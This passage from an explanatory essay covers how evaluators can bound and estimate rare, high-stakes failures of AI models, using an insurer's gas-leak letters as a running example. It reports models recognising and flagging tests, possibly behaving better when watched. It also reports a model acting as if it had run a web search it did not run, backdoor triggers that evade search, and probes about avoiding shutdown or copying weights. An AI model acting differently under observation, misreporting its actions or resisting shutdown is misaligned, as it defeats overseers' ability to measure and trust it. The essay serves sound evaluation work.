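- The true demonstrator must be among the models that the imitator considers. Cohen and Hutter concede that this is often infeasible, because no computer model matches a person exactly.
- α must be well below the initial probability of the true model, which nobody knows. If α is too large, the imitator may discard the truth, and if it is very small, the imitator may ask constantly.
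- The world must respond to an act in the same way whoever chose it. Customers who react differently when they learn that a machine decided their claim would violate this.
- The demonstrator must be available to answer, and must answer as they would have acted anyway. A clerk who has come to trust the model may answer its questions carelessly.

The largest obstacle is computation. The small version could list all its models, but a realistic one would have to track an astronomical number of programs that might describe a person, and nobody knows how to do this or approximate it reliably.

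If somebody could build such an imitator, it would also make reward training safer. The imitator never overestimates the probability of a human act, so a model within 10 nats of it is also within 10 nats of the real human. That solves the problem of the imitator differing from the human, but 10 nats is still enough for a model to routinely do something a person does once in 22,000 tasks. Kwa and colleagues' result also applies even to a perfect model of the human.

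Later work avoids tracking so many models by assuming that what is safe in one situation is probably safe in similar ones. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, proved that this assumption isn't enough. In the worst case, an algorithm must either keep asking for help at a steady rate forever or be almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if its human mentor could always avoid one. Their algorithm avoids this dilemma if the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. Over time, it then rarely asks for help and adds little risk.

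*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the result from avoiding disaster to doing the job nearly as well as the mentor, but learning can be extremely slow. The guaranteed average shortfall shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of features that describe a situation. With ten features, halving the shortfall takes about four million times as many steps. The assumption about similar situations is also hard to satisfy in an insurance office. Two boiler claims may be identical except for the words "smells of gas". The algorithm needs a measure of similarity that puts them far apart, so the person who designs that measure has to know that gas matters.

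The insurer could already build a cruder version by training several models separately and sending every claim on which they disagree to a clerk. Cohen and colleagues think that such a group of models may be a step in the right direction, but they hesitate to endorse it where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every plausible account of what the human would do. Models trained on the same letters are likely to have the same gaps. If none of them has learned what a clerk does about a gas leak, they may all agree to pay for the boiler, and the claim won't be sent to a clerk.

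## Testing for divergence in rare, high-stakes decisions

The insurer's reviewer wants to know whether the model would ignore a gas leak that a customer mentions in passing. About one letter in 100,000 mentions one. If the reviewer draws 4,000 letters at random from the files, the chance that at least one mentions a gas leak is 1 − 0.99999^4,000, or about 4%. The other 96% of the time, the sample contains no such letter, so a perfect score is no evidence of how the model handles gas leaks.

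### What random sampling can establish

A long run without failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the model fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn reaches 3. A reviewer who sees no failures in n trials can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure. A single failure in n trials raises the limit to about 4.7/n.

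The limit a test puts on the failure rate depends on what the reviewer counts as a trial. Three million random letters contain about 30 that mention gas. If the model handles all 30 correctly, the reviewer can conclude that fewer than one letter in a million leads to an ignored leak. A customer with a leak cares about the rate among letters that report one, and 30 letters are only enough to show that this rate is below about 10%.

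Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) used random sampling on a very large scale in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Another model then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehavior. The researchers analyzed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates they measured after release. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and found 35.2, mostly because their test setup didn't quite match the real one.

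An insurer could, and probably should, replay last year's letters in the same way. But Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear in a simulation of one million.

### Why the human side is harder

A 3% failure rate shows a divergence from the clerks only if the clerks fail at some other rate, so the reviewer has to test people too. To tell a human rate p₁ from a model rate p₂, the number of subjects needed on each side is roughly

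n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from requiring the test to detect a real difference 80% of the time and to report a difference only 5% of the time when there is none. For a human rate of 1% and a model rate of 3%, the formula gives about 770 people and 770 model runs. For rates of 0.1% and 0.3%, it gives about 7,800 of each.

Extra runs of the model cost little money, but they help only up to a point. Even if the reviewer knew the model's 3% exactly, the test would need nearly 400 people. Each clerk can provide only one fair trial, because a clerk who has just seen one gas letter will look out for the next. The wargame with 214 national security experts had an unusually large human baseline for its field, but that baseline would be too small for this test.

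### Building the rare situation on purpose

The reviewer can avoid most of the sampling by writing gas letters for the test. The overall rate of ignored leaks is the frequency of gas letters multiplied by the share of them that the model gets wrong. The reviewer can find the frequency by searching the insurer's files. If the model phones the customer in response to each of 3,000 different gas letters, the share it gets wrong is probably below 0.1%, and the overall rate is below one in 100 million letters. Random sampling would need 300 million letters to show this. Writing the letters also makes it practical to measure a human baseline, since every clerk in the test can get one.

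The letters have to differ from one another, because running the model 3,000 times on one letter gives the failure rate for that letter only, and a small change in wording can change the rate enormously. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a model write 25 innocent rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, then estimated how likely several small open models were to comply. For a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for Microsoft's Phi-4 was about one in a million with the original wording and 19% with the worst of the 25 rewordings. Safety training teaches models to refuse such requests, so results for ordinary claims letters may be less sensitive to wording, but a reviewer shouldn't assume that they are.

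A more serious weakness is that people can only write the situations they think of. A reviewer who thinks of gas may not think of carbon monoxide or a ceiling about to collapse.

Hard cases also poorly predict how often models misbehave in normal use. OpenAI's standard tests include prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. When a type of misbehavior became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next, these prompts predicted the direction of the change 54% of the time, compared with 92% for the conversations replayed by Williams and colleagues.

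### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A test can help predict failures even when none occurs, because some inputs bring the model closer to failing than others. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this to forecast how likely the worst input in a much larger set is to produce a bad behavior. The researchers measure this probability for each test input, which can be far too small to notice in a few samples, and then extrapolate from the ten highest.

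Suppose the reviewer tests 1,000 letters and measures, for each one, the probability that the model deletes the customer's record. One letter in 100 has a probability of at least 0.00001, and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 0.001. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 11.5 and 6.9, so the figure falls by 40% when letters become ten times as rare. If it keeps falling at this rate, it will be 4.1 at one letter in 10,000 and 2.5 at one in 100,000, which correspond to probabilities of 1.6% and 8%. The reviewer has seen no deletions, but should expect about one of the next 100,000 letters to have at least an 8% chance of causing one.

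The forecast depends on this trend continuing as a straight line on a suitable scale. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs and lows, gives some reason to expect that it will. Jones and colleagues tested such forecasts on requests for instructions on making dangerous substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the worst of 90,000, they were within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time.

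Another of their experiments is closer to the insurer's problem because it tested choices. They wrote 100,000 standing instructions for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, such as telling it to act as a health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about gaining power, avoiding shutdown and moving its own weights elsewhere. On the hard questions, where no instruction in the small sample had made the bad choice more likely than not, the forecast of the highest probability was off by 0.14 on average, compared with 0.18 for a simpler method. The gain is modest, and a model's answers to such questions may not match what it does in real work.

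Jones and colleagues forecast at most three orders of magnitude ahead, and only for inputs of the same kinds as those they had tested. In practice, the gas letters fail the second condition. A sample of 1,000 letters will almost certainly contain no gas letters, so its ten worst letters will be ordinary ones, and the line will describe how bad ordinary letters can get.

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) show that the forecast can be far too low when the test set lacks a rare kind of input. They also tried it on real user prompts marked as toxic, counting a reply as a failure if it began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

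They propose training the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version cut it by a factor of 3.2. But they warn that training on a risk score can spoil it as a measure, since a model may learn to score well without being any safer. The insurer could more simply write a few hundred gas letters and make a separate forecast for them.

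### Making failures common and correcting for it

*Importance sampling* is a way to estimate how often a rare failure happens by studying a system that fails often. Suppose the model ignores a particular gas letter once in 10,000 runs, while an altered copy ignores it half the time. If each bad reply is 5,000 times as likely to come from the copy as from the original, the reviewer counts it as 1/5,000 of a failure. The estimate is 0.5 × 1/5,000, or one in 10,000, and it takes only a few hundred runs of the copy.

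Angell and colleagues make the altered copy by *steering*, or adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity to push it toward harmful answers. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also showed that checking only a model's most likely answer can miss many failures. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave its single most likely answer to each, but it complied at least once with 74% of them when it answered each request 10,000 times. The method requires access to the model's weights and a reliable judge of which answers are harmful. The copy also has to fail in the same ways as the original, because the estimate misses any failure that the copy never produces.

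A vendor that has trained its model to avoid a particular failure can use that training to make the altered copy. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) studied a model retrained to write a secure check of a secret code. The model failed if it wrote a plain comparison, whose running time can leak information about the secret. The original and retrained models typically had no failures in 2,000 attempts each, so those attempts didn't show whether the training had helped.

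The researchers calculated how training had changed the probability of each next word, then reversed that change and continued past the original model until failures became common. At the setting they chose, 124 of 1,024 attempts failed. From those failures they estimated the failure rate and how quickly it was changing, and extrapolated back to the trained model. Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of a direct measurement, and the method worked for rates down to about one in 100,000. It requires the failure to become frequent when the effect of training is reversed, which may not happen with gas leaks if the vendor never trained the model on them.

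The insurer may have no access to the model's internals. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's replies. It estimates the probability of a rare event in stages. If 10% of prompts produce a long reply, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an enormous one, then an enormous reply has a probability of 0.001. Each stage starts from the prompts that passed the previous one, so the search never has to find a one-in-1,000 event by chance. The researchers estimated how likely a model was to produce a far too long reply with as few as 200 queries, and they applied the method to several models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

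Those probabilities apply to artificial prompts that a program assembles from random numbers. Eshra and colleagues say they are not estimates of how often the behavior occurs in real use. The method also requires a behavior that varies by degree, such as how long a reply is, so it doesn't work for a yes-or-no choice such as whether a model phones the customer about the gas.

### Estimating a failure without finding one

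Each of these methods works only if it produces some failures, or at least near misses, but a hidden switch might respond only to a trigger that no search can find. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) therefore explores ways to estimate the probability of an output without seeing it.

They used tiny language models with one, two or four layers, and picked outputs with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To learn the true values, they ran each model on about four billion random inputs. Each estimation method got only about 65,000 runs. One of the methods that didn't search for failures worked roughly as follows:

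1. Record the model's internal state just before it chooses a word, for many random inputs.
2. Split each state into two parts that are uncorrelated across the inputs.
3. Assume that the parts are also independent, and pair every first part with every second part. Ten thousand recorded states yield 100 million artificial ones.
4. Count how many of the artificial states would produce the output in question.

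Wu and Hilton tested ways to estimate the probability of a rare model output. Extrapolating from a probability distribution fitted to the model's logits (its raw output scores) beat plain sampling but did worse than importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the output. They still see promise in extrapolation because search can fail completely. For example, nobody can find an input that gives a chosen result from a secure hash function (a program that scrambles its input), but we can estimate the chance of that result by treating the output as random.

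Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that the two approaches err in opposite directions. Search often finds nothing, which gives an estimate of exactly zero, while the pairing method tends to overestimate. For an insurer worried about gas leaks, a false zero is the worse mistake. Their own method, which moves through the internal states in stages, was often more accurate, but the older pairing method did better when they penalized underestimates heavily. They tested only small models. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a way to estimate a network's average output without any sampling, but the method has good guarantees only for untrained networks. None of these methods is ready for use on a model that handles claims.

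### Driving, where imitation fails in the hard cases

Self-driving cars provide a real-world test of learning from human demonstrators. In *Imitation Is Not Enough*, Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022) trained driving systems for Waymo on over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. They compared four methods: plain copying of the recorded drivers; a stronger form of imitation in which the system also practices in a simulator; reinforcement learning alone; and copying combined with reinforcement learning. A simple reward penalized the car for getting too close to other vehicles or to the edge of the road.

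To find hard scenarios, they trained a program to predict which segments would lead to a collision or a near miss if an existing planner drove them. They then measured how often each system hit something or left the road. These are the failure rates of systems trained on the full range of scenarios:

| System | All scenarios | Hardest 10% | Hardest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copying | 4.35% | 6.72% | 9.74% |
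| Imitation with practice | 2.48% | 4.22% | 7.28% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 6.66% | 4.64% | 5.29% |
| Copying plus reinforcement learning | 3.35% | 2.88% | 3.72% |

The imitator with practice had the lowest overall failure rate, but in the hardest 1% of scenarios it failed about twice as often as the combined system. A reviewer who looked only at the average would have picked the system that was worse in the dangerous cases. Training on the hardest 10% of scenarios helped both systems, but in the hardest 1% the combined system still failed 38% less often (2.59% against 4.21%).

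Lu and colleagues think imitation fails here because the recordings contain few examples of such situations and don't indicate that even a small collision matters. The reward supplies that information. This is evidence that reward training doesn't always make an imitator more dangerous, although a penalty for hitting things is much harder to exploit than a reward for saving money.

The comparison has some flaws. The combined system trained on hard scenarios covered only 88% of the distance that the human drivers had covered, against 97% for the imitator, so some of its safety may come from timid driving. The simulation may also have made the combined system look worse than it was, because the other cars replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react. In 15 of 40 sampled failures of the combined system, another car drove into it because it was no longer where the recorded car had been.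 The same thing happened in 6 of 40 sampled failures of the imitator.

### When the model suspects a test

Unlike a driving system, a language model may identify a scenario as a test, and it may then behave better than it would in real use. In Williams and colleagues' alignment tests of GPT-5.2, 1.2% to 26.8% of samples contained reasoning that stated the model was being tested, compared with 0.018% in real use.

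A model that suspects it is being tested might still behave exactly as it would otherwise. But a reviewer who can't rule out a change in behavior has much less evidence than the full set of trials would otherwise provide. Suppose the model handles 3,000 gas letters without a failure but suspects a test in 90% of them. Only 300 trials then show what it does when it suspects nothing, and the upper limit on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. Even the 1% limit assumes that the model always mentions its suspicions where the reviewer can read them.

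Tests are easy for models to recognize. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. It seemed to rely on obvious signs such as exam-style questions. Models can identify a test when asked more often than they mention unprompted that they might be in one.

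Replayed conversations came much closer to real use on all these measures, which suggests that the reviewer can make better gas letters by adding one sentence about the smell to real letters about boilers. These can then be mixed in with ordinary work. For agents that use tools, the simulated environment has to be convincing too. Williams and colleagues had a model imitate the responses of real software, then showed GPT-5.4 a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first, GPT-5.4 chose the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. After the researchers gave the simulator access to the original code and past responses, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. As with the letters, a different detector might still notice a difference.

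People also behave differently in tests. A clerk who knows that someone is watching will probably read more carefully, so the test needs to be disguised for the people in the human baseline too.

### What a tester can report

Suppose the reviewer adds a sentence about gas to 3,000 real letters, and the model phones the customer every time. The reviewer also slips one such letter into the work of each of 300 clerks, and six of them miss the leak. An honest report could make these statements:

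- On letters like these, the model ignores fewer than about one leak in 1,000, with 95% confidence.
- The clerks ignored 2%, and their true rate is probably between 0.7% and 4.3%. The model is therefore not a close imitation of the clerks in this situation, because it is more careful than they are.
- The model's reasoning mentioned a possible test in 400 of the 3,000 cases. Without those cases, the limit is about 1.2 leaks in 1,000.
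- The added sentences covered 40 ways in which a customer might mention gas. The reviewer tested no other emergencies.

The reviewer can't say in the report that the model is safe in emergencies, or that it acts as a clerk would in untested situations. If the reviewer tests 20 kinds of emergency, the limits also need to be looser. Each limit has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so at least one of the 20 could easily be wrong. To be 95% confident in all 20 together, the reviewer should use 6/n for each instead of 3/n.

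The report should give the method's track record alongside its forecast. For example, "about one in 100,000, by a method that was off by more than a factor of three in 4 of 41 trials" is useful if those trials resembled this one. The report should also name the model version and the exact prompt, and the reviewer should rerun the letters if either changes.
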